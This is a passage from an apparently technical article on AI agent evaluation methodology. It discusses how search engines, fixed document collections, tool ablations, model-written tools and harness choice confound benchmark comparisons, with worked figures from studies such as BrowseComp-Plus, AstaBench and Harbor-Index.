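The scores by category make that explanation less certain. On full research projects, Asta v0 scored 68.8% and ReAct 36.1%, but on coding, Asta v0 scored 47.6% and ReAct 55.0%. Across the three categories other than research projects, Asta v0 averages 47.7% and ReAct 46.7%, so almost the entire lead comes from the projects. Asta v0 spent $12.57 on each project, about 26 times as much as ReAct. The tools, models, harness and spending all differed, and any of them could have produced the lead.

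Asta Paper Finder, which has the middle label, scored 39.7% on a test of finding papers, against 26.4% for ReAct with GPT-5. Both searched the same date-limited collection, so better sources don't explain the gap. Newer models don't explain it either, because Paper Finder ran on Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o, which are both older than GPT-5. The likely causes are therefore Paper Finder's tools and harness.

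A custom interface can also hurt. On a test of setting up and running published machine-learning experiments, GPT-5 scored 41.1% in ReAct and 3.6% in Smolagents Coder, a general agent that acts by writing code. The sandboxes were equivalent. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for workflows like ReAct's, at the expense of others. The test has only 45 problems, but the gap is far larger than the reported uncertainty. An evaluator who tried GPT-5 only in Smolagents Coder would have concluded that it could hardly do the task.

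### How BrowseComp-Plus fixes the search engine

AstaBench covers many kinds of work and lets agents use their own tools. BrowseComp-Plus is narrower and stricter, and takes its questions from BrowseComp. BrowseComp supplies answers but not the supporting pages, so Chen and colleagues had to find those pages before they could create a fixed collection.

They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it search the web for evidence. It failed on 124 of the 1,266 questions, and they dropped another 137 because they couldn't download at least one of the pages. Fourteen student annotators spent more than 400 hours on the remaining 1,005. For every clue in a question, the annotators marked the text that supported it and searched for more evidence where some was missing. Of the 1,005 questions, 830 passed.

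A collection with only supporting pages would make searching too easy, so Chen and colleagues added distractors, which are pages that look relevant but don't contain the answer. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and a Google search service returned up to 100 results for each simpler question. The final collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of about 6 supporting documents and 76 distractors per question. Because o3 collected the initial evidence, the remaining questions may suit o3 slightly better than other models, although the annotators' own searches should have reduced any bias.

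Each model then ran with the same search tool, once with BM25 behind it and once with the neural engine, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. These are four of the results from August 2025, in per cent:

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain | Searches per question with the neural engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.90 | 70.12 | 14.22 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58 | 35.42 | 20.84 | 8.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 28.67 | 42.89 | 14.22 | 18.4 |
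| Search-R1-32B | 3.86 | 10.36 | 6.50 | 1.7 |

These are the original grades, from before Hsu and colleagues regraded GPT-5's runs.

All four models improved with the better engine while making slightly fewer searches than with BM25, so the gains did not come from extra searching. Search-R1-32B gained the fewest points. It made fewer than two searches per question, which gave it few chances to benefit from better results.

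### How unmatched engines reverse a ranking

Suppose one paper reports a score for GPT-4.1 with the neural engine, and another reports a score for GPT-OSS-120B with BM25. A third paper copies both scores into a table, where GPT-4.1 leads by 6.75 points, 35.42 to 28.67. A reader would conclude that GPT-4.1 is the better search agent.

With the same engine behind both models, the result reverses. GPT-OSS-120B leads by 14.09 points if both use BM25 and by 7.47 if both use the neural engine. The misleading gap is the sum of a model difference and an engine difference, and there are two ways to split it:

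6.75 = −14.09 + 20.84

6.75 = −7.47 + 14.22

The first line compares the models when both use BM25, then adds what the neural engine gives GPT-4.1. The second compares them when both use the neural engine, then adds what that engine gives GPT-OSS-120B. In both, the engine adds enough points to hide a clear loss for GPT-4.1. However, effort is still unmatched, because GPT-OSS-120B ran at its highest effort setting and made about twice as many searches. Its lead therefore applies to these settings and might shrink at lower ones.

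The choice of search engine can change which model scores higher, even when both models use the same one. With BM25, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.04% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 14.34%. With the neural engine, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28.67% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.75%. Both comparisons are fair because the two models had the same engine in each. An evaluator who uses only one engine can't discover that the ranking changes, so a general claim about search ability needs at least two.

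### Choosing which tools to share

An evaluator who holds the engine and the documents constant still has to decide which tools to offer. Chen and colleagues kept the neural engine and reran two models with an additional tool that returns a document's full text. They changed the prompt only to mention the new tool.

| Model | Search only (%) | Search and document reader (%) | Documents opened per question |
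|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35.42 | 43.61 | 1.85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.36 | 11.69 | 0.27 |

Adding the document reader raised GPT-4.1's score by 8.2 points and Qwen3-32B's by 1.3, as Qwen3-32B seldom opened a document. GPT-4.1's lead grew from 25 points to 32, even though both models had the same tools in each condition. An evaluator could therefore make the gap between closed and open models look smaller by leaving the reader out, and could still truthfully report that the models had matched tools.

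Leaving a tool out of only one agent's set can distort the comparison more. GPT-4.1 with the document reader scored 43.61, while GPT-OSS-120B without it scored 42.89. Someone comparing those scores could correctly write that both agents searched the same documents with the same engine, but the comparison would make GPT-4.1's 7.47-point deficit with matched tools look like a narrow win.

The choice of tools should depend on the claim being tested. If the claim is about a product, the shared tools should resemble what the product's users have. If it is about a model's general ability to search, the evaluator should compare the systems with both a minimal set and a fuller one to see whether the ranking depends on the tools. In both cases, the evaluator should choose the tools before seeing any scores, because otherwise it is too easy to keep the tools that favour the preferred agent.

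### What a frozen collection costs in realism

A fixed collection makes tests repeatable by removing much of what makes the web difficult. Its pages never change or disappear, and Chen and colleagues had already excluded questions that depended on pages they couldn't download. They also removed 42 questions that required distances from Google Maps, because a stored page can't replace a live map service. AstaBench likewise leaves out questions from its source datasets that can't be answered with its shared tools. A high score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent handles tasks that require live or interactive sources.

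Size is another concern. A collection of 100,195 documents, assembled around 830 questions, contains a far higher proportion of useful pages than the web does. To test whether this affects the results, Chen and colleagues added documents from FineWeb-Edu, a large set of educational web pages. This increased the collection to 9,771,311 documents, nearly 100 times its original size (the paper describes it as roughly 10 times). They ran two models on both versions:

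| Model | Engine | Original collection (%) | Enlarged collection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | BM25 | 3.49 | 5.42 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 10.36 | 7.11 |
| Search-R1-32B | BM25 | 3.86 | 4.72 |
| Search-R1-32B | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 10.36 | 8.33 |

The neural engine did worse because some of the new documents displaced useful ones from the top five. BM25, which gives more weight to rare words, did better, probably because the larger collection gave it better estimates of which words are rare.

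Chen and colleagues conclude that the larger collection does not change how the engines and agents rank. The neural engine stayed ahead for both models, but its advantage fell from 6.9 points to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B and from 6.5 to 3.6 for Search-R1-32B. These were the two weakest models in the study, and they hardly searched. The test provides no direct evidence about agents like GPT-5, which make more than 20 searches per question and might be better at working around the extra documents.

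Li, Zhang and colleagues later tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with terminal tools on larger document collections, again using 100 questions. Doubling the collection to about 200,000 documents lowered accuracy by 13.6 points and raised the average number of tool calls from 38.5 to 86.9. At about 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 runs ended when they reached the limit on tool calls. The terminal agent's 11-point win over the neural search engine therefore may not hold for larger collections.

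The size of the collection may also affect how much the choice of harness matters. With GPT-5.4, Vuong and colleagues' harness beat OpenResearcher by 3.49 points on the standard BrowseComp-Plus collection, 8.62 on 6 million Wikipedia articles and 12.28 on 553 million web documents. This suggests that testing on a small collection can understate the value of better search tools. The evidence is weak, though, because the three tests also use different questions, and the test on the largest collection has only 57, so the 12.28-point lead amounts to seven questions.

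Some evaluators keep the live web and restrict access to it instead. In Princeton University's *SciConBench*, agents use web tools to answer scientific questions for which experts have already written conclusions, while the harness blocks certain content to prevent contamination. This preserves more of the web's variety, but the accessible pages can still change. An evaluator comparing two agents on the live web should therefore run both over the same period rather than reuse an older score for either.

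## Measuring how much the tools contribute

Giving two agents the same tools removes a confounder, but it doesn't show how much the tools contributed to either agent's score. Both might have scored just as well without tools, or one might depend on them for nearly every answer. To find out, an evaluator has to change the tools while keeping everything else the same.

### Kinds of tool ablation

Evaluators can change the tools in four main ways:

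| What the agent gets | What the difference from the normal agent shows |
|---|---|
| No tools, and no mention of them in the prompt | The net effect of having tools, including any harm they do |
| Tool descriptions, but calls that return nothing useful | The value of the tools' output |
| A weaker or stronger backend behind the same interface | The effect of better or worse output |
| A perfect ("oracle") tool that always returns what the agent needs | The points lost to imperfect tool results, and the errors that remain without them |

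Some agents can't do their task without certain tools, so "no tools" in a study of such an agent means no optional tools. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) removes monitoring, chat and project-management tools from an agent that investigates faults in running software. It keeps the command line and the file-patching tool because the agent needs them to finish the task or to reach the other tools.

Removing one tool at a time can make a useful tool look worthless, because another tool may do the same work. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests agents on translating advanced mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The agents can search Lean's library with a tool called Loogle and try out code in an interactive session. On a set of 72 problems, agents missing either tool alone solved about as many as the fully equipped agent, whose score varied by up to two problems over three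 runs. An agent without the library search may test its guesses in the interactive session instead, so a study also needs to remove tools in combination, as *AutoformBench* does.

A tool can also help during training even if the agent later stops using it. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes an agent trained with reinforcement learning to answer questions about images. It used its tools in about 20% of cases early in training and later abandoned them, so removing them at test time would have changed little. But an otherwise identical agent trained without tools scored 58.1%, a drop of 1.1%. Early tool use may have given the first agent more varied attempts to learn from, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

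Even the list of tools in the prompt affects the score. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), agents operate a computer by clicking through its screens or by calling tools. When the prompt described all 158 tools instead of a filtered selection, accuracy on the tasks where tools help fell from 24.9% to 18.0%, and the model became less likely to call tools.

### The cost of calling a tool

Comparing an agent with and without tools shows only the net effect, which can hide a large benefit and a large harm. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measure the two separately. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who wrote about disclosing the harness.) They tested three models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with a calculator as the only tool. They also tested them on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, with tools for searching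 and reading sentences, comparing values and calculating. They presented each question in its original form and in four versions with distracting sentences added.

Every model answered the questions under four conditions:

1. **Plain reasoning:** the model works step by step and has no tools.
2. **Tool-style prompt:** the prompt uses the format of a tool-calling agent, but there are no tools.
3. **Dead tool:** the model can make calls, but the reply is a placeholder.
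4. **Real tool:** the calls work.

Each step in this chain adds one thing, so the differences add up to the whole gap:

score with real tools − score with plain reasoning = format cost + protocol overhead + execution gain

The format cost is the change from condition 1 to condition 2. The protocol overhead is the change from 2 to 3, when the model starts making calls and reading replies. The execution gain is the change from 3 to 4. These are the results, averaged over all five versions of the questions:

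| Test | Model | Plain reasoning (%) | Format cost | Protocol overhead | Execution gain | Real tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 85.44 | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | 52.08 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | 91.40 | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | 75.76 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1-mini | 90.72 | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | 76.60 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | 74.79 | −3.87 | −14.23 | +15.63 | 72.32 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-32B | 84.15 | −0.17 | −1.91 | +0.96 | 83.03 |
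| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 87.06 | −1.40 | −0.78 | +1.57 | 86.44 |

All three models did worse with tools on both tests, and much worse with the calculator. Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the calling protocol a "tool-use tax". Every model scored more than 20 points higher with a working calculator than with one that didn't work, but the calculator's output mostly helped with problems that the models could already solve without it. Of the GSM8K problems that a model solved only when the calculator worked, it also solved between 89.6% and 95.4% by plain reasoning. On HotpotQA the figure for GPT-4.1-mini was only 56.1%, so the tools there more often helped with questions it couldn't answer by plain reasoning.

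The protocol overhead measured on GSM8K is probably an overestimate, because the tool prompt requires the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic. A model that follows this instruction can't solve a problem when the calculator returns a placeholder, so the dead-tool score is a misleading baseline, as it was for Ma and colleagues' image-cropping tool.

Adding the overhead and the execution gain cancels this distortion, which affects them with opposite signs. Moving from the tool-style prompt to a working calculator lowered the score by 32.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 10.2 for GPT-4.1-mini and only 2.8 for Qwen3-32B. So most of Qwen3-32B's 15.6-point loss came from the prompt format, although the table makes the calling protocol look like the main cause.

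The tax also appears in Zhang and colleagues' own scores on questions without distracting text, although they present it as a problem that arises when such text is present. On the original GSM8K questions, which contain no distractors, the calculator lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 39.8 points, GPT-4.1-mini's by 17.8 and Qwen3-32B's by 16.4. All three losses are larger than the averages over the five versions.

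The study also includes a perfect calculator, which returns the correct final answer whatever the model types in. It raised Qwen3-4B from 52.08% to 89.20% and Qwen3-32B from 75.76% to 93.40%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.24%, 8.5 points below its score with no calculator. It often reported a different answer from the correct one the tool returned, an error that better arithmetic can't fix. By contrast, removing the distractors from the text changed the three models' scores by four points or less.

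Part of the tool-use tax depends on the harness. Many failed runs stopped after too few calculations, so Zhang and colleagues added a small classifier that can make the model continue when it is about to answer. On held-out questions, this raised Qwen3-4B from 50.64% to 69.12%, and prompts to reflect between calculations raised it further to 74.88%. The gain for Qwen3-32B was under four points. A measured tool-use tax is therefore specific to the model, prompt and harness tested. Giving models a calculator for problems they can mostly solve unaided is also an unfavourable case for tools.

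### Perfect search and better search

An oracle test is more informative when the model can't work out the answer alone. In BrowseComp-Plus, the fixed collection used earlier to match search tools, Chen and colleagues knew which documents supported each answer, so they could skip the search and put all those documents in the prompt.

| Model | Normal search, neural engine (%) | All supporting documents supplied (%) |
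|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35.42 | 93.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.36 | 83.25 |
| Difference | 25.06 | 10.24 |

In normal search, GPT-4.1 answered more than three times as many questions as Qwen3-32B. When both models were given the documents, its lead shrank to about ten points. Most of the original gap therefore came from searching rather than reading. This is consistent with the retrieval records, in which GPT-4.1 found 36.89% of the supporting documents on its own and Qwen3-32B found 7.80%.

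Six of the remaining ten points are unrelated to comprehension too. They come from 50 of the 830 questions, for which the supporting documents were too long for Qwen3-32B's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. GPT-4.1's remaining errors do seem to be reasoning errors, because human annotators confirmed that the documents contained enough information to answer the questions.

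However, the oracle condition changes more than the search. It also removes the irrelevant documents that a real search returns, and it lifts the normal tool's limit of 512 tokens per document. It therefore doesn't test whether the model can pick the right passage out of misleading results, which is also a kind of reading. The 83.25% is best treated as Qwen3-32B's score under ideal conditions.

Other pairs of models can find nearly the same evidence and still differ in accuracy. *Rerank Before You Reason* (2026) compares agents built on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, both using a re-ranker, a second model that reorders the search results before the agent sees them. At high effort and with 50 results re-ranked, the shares of supporting documents the two agents found differed by under three points, while their accuracy differed by about seven. The smaller model's weakness here seems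 to lie more in using the evidence than in finding it.

When perfect search isn't available, swapping one real backend for another gives partial information. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, the word-matching engine BM25 and a re-ranker. The agent reached an accuracy comparable to the 70.1% that GPT-5 had scored with the neural engine. Chen and colleagues had measured just 34.58% for GPT-OSS-20B with the neural engine. The re-ranker improved accuracy by 20.45% over the same set-up without it, which is too little to explain the whole difference, so other parts of the set-up must have helped too. Because GPT-5 did not get the re-ranker, the similar scores don't show which model is better.

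Replacing one tool with another sometimes makes little difference. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) ran one large open-weight model in two harnesses, first with the live web and then with a fixed collection. The live web raised the share of questions solved at least once in eight attempts by 2.4 points in one harness and 2.9 in the other. Changing the harness changed that share by about seven points. Both changes hardly affected the average score per attempt.

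### Tools written by a stronger model

Developers increasingly have language models write tools for agents, and these tools can contain procedures that the agent's own model could not have worked out. Of two earlier projects on web-browsing agents, one found that tools help weaker models more, and the other found that they help stronger models more. The two projects used tools from different sources and tested different sets of models.

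Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, reran both systems and a third under common conditions. All three combine a harness with a set of tools. WALT has an average of eight tools per website, apparently written by GPT-5-mini, and SkillWeaver has 88, based on runs by GPT-4o. Hybrid-Agent has 437, which are programming interfaces that people wrote for the websites. The researchers tested five models in each harness, with the tools on and off. These are the changes in success rate, in points, on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites:

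| Model | WALT (tools by GPT-5-mini) | SkillWeaver (tools by GPT-4o) | Hybrid-Agent (tools by people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −2.0 | −1.8 | +13.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.2 | +1.3 | +19.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.1 | −2.4 | +16.5 |
| Mistral Large | +4.9 | −0.7 | +14.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | +4.2 | +2.1 | +12.4 |

The human-written tools helped every model, but the model-written tools consistently helped only models that were clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. In WALT, the three models that scored below GPT-5-mini without tools all improved on both WebArena and a second benchmark with more visual tasks. In SkillWeaver, GPT-5-nano was the only model clearly weaker than GPT-4o and the only one that improved on both benchmarks.

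"Weaker" here means a lower score without tools in the same harness, and the models' ranking can change between harnesses. Grok 4.1 Fast scored higher than GPT-5-mini in SkillWeaver but lower in WALT. The default setting in WALT's code suggests which model wrote its tools, but neither its paper nor its repository names the model. Many of the changes are only one or two points, so chance could explain some of the pattern.

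A second experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the author directly. Lou and colleagues had three different models write WALT's tools for one website, a copy of the discussion site Reddit, and gave each set to the same three agents:

| Author of the tools | GPT-5 (%) | GPT-5-mini (%) | GPT-5-nano (%) | GPT-5's lead over GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 47.4 | 38.6 | 17.5 | 29.9 |
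| GPT-4o | 37.7 | 31.6 | 24.6 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39.5 | 33.3 | 27.2 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 43.0 | 29.8 | 18.4 |

GPT-5-nano gained from every set of tools, and most from GPT-5's. GPT-5-mini gained only from GPT-5's tools and lost points with its own. The researchers describe this as a transfer of ability from stronger models to weaker ones through the tools.

A shared toolset can therefore make a weak model look more capable than it is, even in a perfectly matched comparison. With GPT-5's tools, GPT-5-nano rises by 12.3 points and GPT-5 by only 0.8, so the gap between them shrinks from 29.9 points to 18.4. GPT-5-nano's gain comes from running procedures that GPT-5 worked out, not from becoming more capable. With the other two toolsets, the gap shrinks further, partly because the tools lower GPT-5's score.

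Shared tools don't always have this effect. Hybrid-Agent's human-written interfaces raised the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano by similar amounts, and GPT-5's lead on WebArena barely grew, from 26.4 to 27.4 points. Evaluators comparing models should therefore report who or what wrote the shared tools and also score every model without them.

Lou and colleagues also turned SkillWeaver's code into written instructions, which an agent could follow, adapt or ignore. GPT-5 did better with these instructions than with the original tools or with no tools. GPT-5-nano did not get the same benefit, perhaps because it struggled to apply the instructions. So some of the knowledge in GPT-4o's tools did help GPT-5, but not as fixed code.

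Records of tool use can't replace a rerun without tools. In WALT, agents succeeded on 56.3% of the tasks where they used no tools and on 32.1% of those where they used two or more. Agents may turn to tools mainly on harder tasks, where they might have done even worse without them, so this gap doesn't mean that the tools lowered the success rate.

### Replacing the toolbox

Dang, Dao and Jiang (2026), in *Open, Reliable, and Collective*, replaced an entire toolbox and kept the models and harnesses the same. Their OpenTools collection has 42 tools, including search, calculation, chemistry and computer vision. They compared it with the 13 tools of an earlier project, OctoTools, on 15 benchmarks that range from visual puzzles to medical questions. The scores are averages over three runs:

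| Model | Harness | No tools (%) | OctoTools toolbox (%) | OpenTools toolbox (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | ReAct | 42.16 | 49.27 | 58.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | OctoTools | 42.16 | 45.84 | 56.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | ReAct | 73.49 | 74.23 | 78.08 |
| GPT-5-mini | OctoTools | 73.49 | 71.10 | 75.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | Multi-agent | 73.49 | 71.67 | 75.15 |

The new toolbox raised every average. Dang and colleagues report relative gains of 18% and 22% for GPT-4o-mini and of 5% to 7% for GPT-5-mini. These percentages exaggerate the difference between the models because GPT-4o-mini starts from a lower score, but it still gained about twice as many points (9.0 and 10.2, against 3.5 to 4.7 for GPT-5-mini). In ReAct, GPT-5-mini led GPT-4o-mini by 31 points without tools, 25 with the old toolbox and 20 with the new one.

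Whether tools appear to help GPT-5-mini depends on the toolbox. Two of the three harnesses scored lower than the model with no tools when they used the old toolbox, but all three scored higher than it when they used the new one.

Dang and colleagues attribute the gains to more reliable tools as well as to wider coverage, but their experiment can't separate the two. The new toolbox has more than three times as many tools, some made for narrow tasks such as solving mazes. In ReAct with GPT-4o-mini, scores rose from 39.66% to 77.11% on a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles and from 76.66% to 98.67% on the number game 24. These two benchmarks accounted for 44% of the average gain across all 15. To isolate the effect of reliability, an evaluator would need to compare better and worse versions of the same tools.

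### Improving the tools around a fixed agent

Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *AT-AT*, come closer to that test. In their system, built at Netflix, a coding agent uses records of another agent's past runs to edit that agent's tools, leaving its model and harness unchanged. On a benchmark of customer service tasks, GPT-4.1 played the service agent, GPT-5.1 played the customer, and Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the tools. They ran every held-out task 30 times with the old tools and 30 times with the new ones.

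| Domain | Original tools (%) | Rewritten tools (%) | Only descriptions rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.17 | 59.17 | 51.33 |
| Retail | 77.00 | 74.67 | 74.08 |
| Telecom | 29.50 | 36.75 | 31.17 |

Only the 7.25-point gain in Telecom from fully rewritten tools was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The Airline gain was almost as large, but it varied too much between tasks to rule out chance. In Retail, one of the rival methods returned the tools unchanged, yet its score was 0.92 points below the original. Differences of about a point in this test therefore mean little, even with 30 runs per task.

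Rewriting only the descriptions gave no significant gain in any domain, so the improvement in Telecom seems to have come from changes to what the tools do. One example is a new tool that finds a customer's phone line from its number. Without it, the agent received a list of three lines and sometimes examined the wrong one. In an Airline task, a customer claimed to have booked a flight ten hours earlier and demanded a refund. With the original tool, which returned the booking date, the agent had the dates it needed but had to calculate the elapsed time itself, and it accepted the claim. The rewritten tool also returned the hours since booking and whether the 24-hour limit had passed, and the agent using it refused the refund.

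Both changes move some reasoning from the agent's model into the tool, much as the tools in *The Tool Illusion* do. The size of the gain also depended on which model rewrote the tools. In further Telecom tests, GPT-4.1 reached 38.42% with tools rewritten by Kimi K3 and 47.58% with tools rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol, though both rewriters received the past runs in a slightly different form than Claude Opus 4.7 did. Someone who saw only the 47.58% score could easily credit the 18-point improvement to a better model. Ravichandran and colleagues note that even their 7-point gain is similar to the gap on the benchmark's public leaderboard between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

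The improvement may not carry over to other agents. When the researchers rewrote the tools using runs from five different models and tested the same five, the average rose by 1.67 points in Airline and 2.59 in Retail but fell by 0.75 in Telecom. None of these changes was significant. Tools developed from one model's mistakes may mainly fix that model's mistakes, so an evaluator who refines a shared toolset should use runs from every model in the comparison or from none.

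## One harness for all, or each model's own

Two agents with identical tools can still score differently because of their harnesses. An evaluator can remove that difference by running every model in the same harness, or keep it by running each model in its own. These designs measure different things and sometimes put different models first. Running every model in several harnesses shows how much the choice of harness matters.

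### What each design measures

When models A and B run the same tasks with the same budget in a common harness c, their scores differ by S(A, c) − S(B, c). Only the models differ, so the gap comes from the models and the training their makers gave them. However, the result holds only for that harness, which may suit one model much better than the other. In an extreme case from the AstaBench results, GPT-5 scored 41.1% in ReAct and 3.6% in Smolagents Coder.

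If the models run in their native harnesses, a and b, the gap has three parts:

S(A, a) − S(B, b) = [S(A, c) − S(B, c)] + [S(A, a) − S(A, c)] − [S(B, b) − S(B, c)]

When models A and B each run in their own harness, the gap between their scores equals the gap in a common harness, plus what A gains from its own harness, minus what B gains from its own. These native scores are meant to show each product at its best, but we can't tell from them alone how much of the gap came from the models.

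Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran nine models on 82 difficult tasks, using a common harness called Terminus-2 and then a second harness. These are five of the results:

| Model | Terminus-2 (%) | Second harness (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.5 | 28.0 (Codex) | +8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.9 | 20.7 (Claude Code) | +4.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.0 | 13.4 (Gemini CLI) | +2.4 |
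| GLM 5.2 | 9.8 | 8.5 (Claude Code) | −1.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8.5 | 6.1 (Claude Code) | −2.4 |

GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 3.6 points when both run in Terminus-2 and by 7.3 when each runs in its own harness. The lead grows by 3.7 points because GPT-5.5 gains 8.5 points from its own harness and Claude Opus 4.8 gains 4.8.

The choice of harness matters even more when comparing closed and open-weight models. GPT-5.5 leads GLM 5.2, the best open-weight model in the test, by 9.7 points in Terminus-2, the common harness, and by 19.5 in the column the paper labels "Native Harness". But GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6 ran in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models. A reader who took the label literally might attribute the whole 19.5-point gap, about twice the gap in Terminus-2, to the models.

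These figures are rough. Each comes from one attempt per task, so GPT-5.5's 8.5-point gain amounts to seven tasks. The tools also differ, because Terminus-2 offers only a command line, with no built-in tools for images or the web.

Changing the harness can greatly change two models' scores without changing the gap between them. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ran models on a small set of coding tasks in SWE-Agent, a harness built for coding, and in its own general-purpose harness. According to figures Zhang and colleagues collected for their argument about disclosing the harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in the general harness, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so Claude led by 22 points in either harness, and an evaluator could have used either one to compare them. But a table that took Claude's score from the general harness and GPT-5's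 from SWE-Agent would have put GPT-5 ahead by 12 points. Another model, o4-mini, lost nearly 48 points, so how it compares with these two depends on the harness.

Comparing models in a common harness cancels only the performance loss they share. To measure how the harness's effect differs between models, an evaluator needs to run every model in every harness.

### Dividing the variation in a grid

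In the earlier four-cell example of training and tools, the interaction was a single number. In a larger grid, each pairing of a model and a harness has its own interaction. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, set out the calculation. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who built the protein agent.) They write the score of each run as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + rerun deviation

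- The model effect is the model's average over all harnesses and runs, minus the overall average.
- The harness effect is the harness's average over all models and runs, minus the overall average.
- The interaction is the pair's average score, minus what the overall average and the two effects predict.
- The rerun deviation is the difference between one run and the average for its pair.

Each set of effects adds up to zero, so the calculation squares them before adding them over all the runs. If every pair has the same number of runs, the four sums add up to the total squared variation around the overall average. Dividing each sum by this total gives the shares for model, harness, interaction and rerun.

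The grid that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026 is small enough to work through. They ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, and allowed 50 steps per task. Their minimal harness keeps the entire history and doesn't retry failed tool calls. The improved one shortens the history, simplifies the tool descriptions, retries failed calls and returns clearer errors. The full one adds self-checks, detection of repeated actions and the ability to return to an earlier state. The scores are averages of two runs:

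| Model | Minimal (%) | Improved (%) | Full (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The overall average is 58.11. Adding GLM-5.1's model effect of 0.06 and the full harness's effect of 5.06 gives an expected score of 63.23. GLM-5.1 actually scored 65.5 in the full harness, so the interaction is about 2.3 points, the amount by which it beat the score expected from the model and harness averages.

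Repeating this for all 18 runs gives the shares:

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 10.1 | 3% |
| Harness | 300.1 | 87% |
| Interaction | 32.6 | 9% |
| Rerun | 3.0 | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the grid differently, by comparing how much each model's score varies across harnesses with how much the scores in each harness vary across models. On average, the variance across harnesses is 7.8 times the variance across models. Wang and colleagues prove that the interaction adds the same amount to both averages, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Without the interaction, the harness sum is about 30 times the model sum.

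The interaction's 9% share is enough to change which model ranks first. GPT-5.4 leads in the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. An evaluator who used only one of these harnesses would have reported a matched comparison whose winner depended on the choice of harness. Some of the leads are tiny, though. Kimi K2.6 wins in the improved harness by half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. The two runs of each model-harness pair never differed by more than a point, which is unusually steady for a test of this size, so the 1% rerun share may be too low.

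### Why other grids point the other way

Wang and colleagues (October 2026) ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, with three runs of each pair, for 8,025 runs in total. The tasks come in four groups: calculating clinical scores, finding facts in long patient histories, working through clinical data, and using hospital web portals. They give these shares, in per cent:

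| Tasks | Model | Harness | Interaction | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73.2 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Long patient histories | 47.4 | 25.4 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Clinical data | 36.4 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 39.8 |
| Web portals | 73.2 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Average | 57.5 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 18.2 |

Here the model accounts for the largest share of the variation on average, while the harness and the interaction between the two together account for about a quarter. On the clinical data tasks, success was so rare that rerunning the same model and harness changed the scores slightly more than changing the model did.

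Shi and colleagues (September 2026) reached a similar conclusion from a much larger test, separate from their 82 difficult tasks. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in Terminus-2 and in its maker's own harness. Scores ran from 0 to 1. After they adjusted for the difficulty of each benchmark, the best and worst models differed by 0.451, which was 5.2 times the difference of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses. They conclude that harness design can't substitute for a capable model.

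Their analysis has no term for the interaction between model and harness, and the design could have measured only part of that interaction. Codex ran only OpenAI's models, Claude Code only Anthropic's, and Gemini CLI only Google's, so the results can't show whether a Claude model would have done better or worse in Codex. A ratio of ranges also isn't comparable with a ratio of squared variation.

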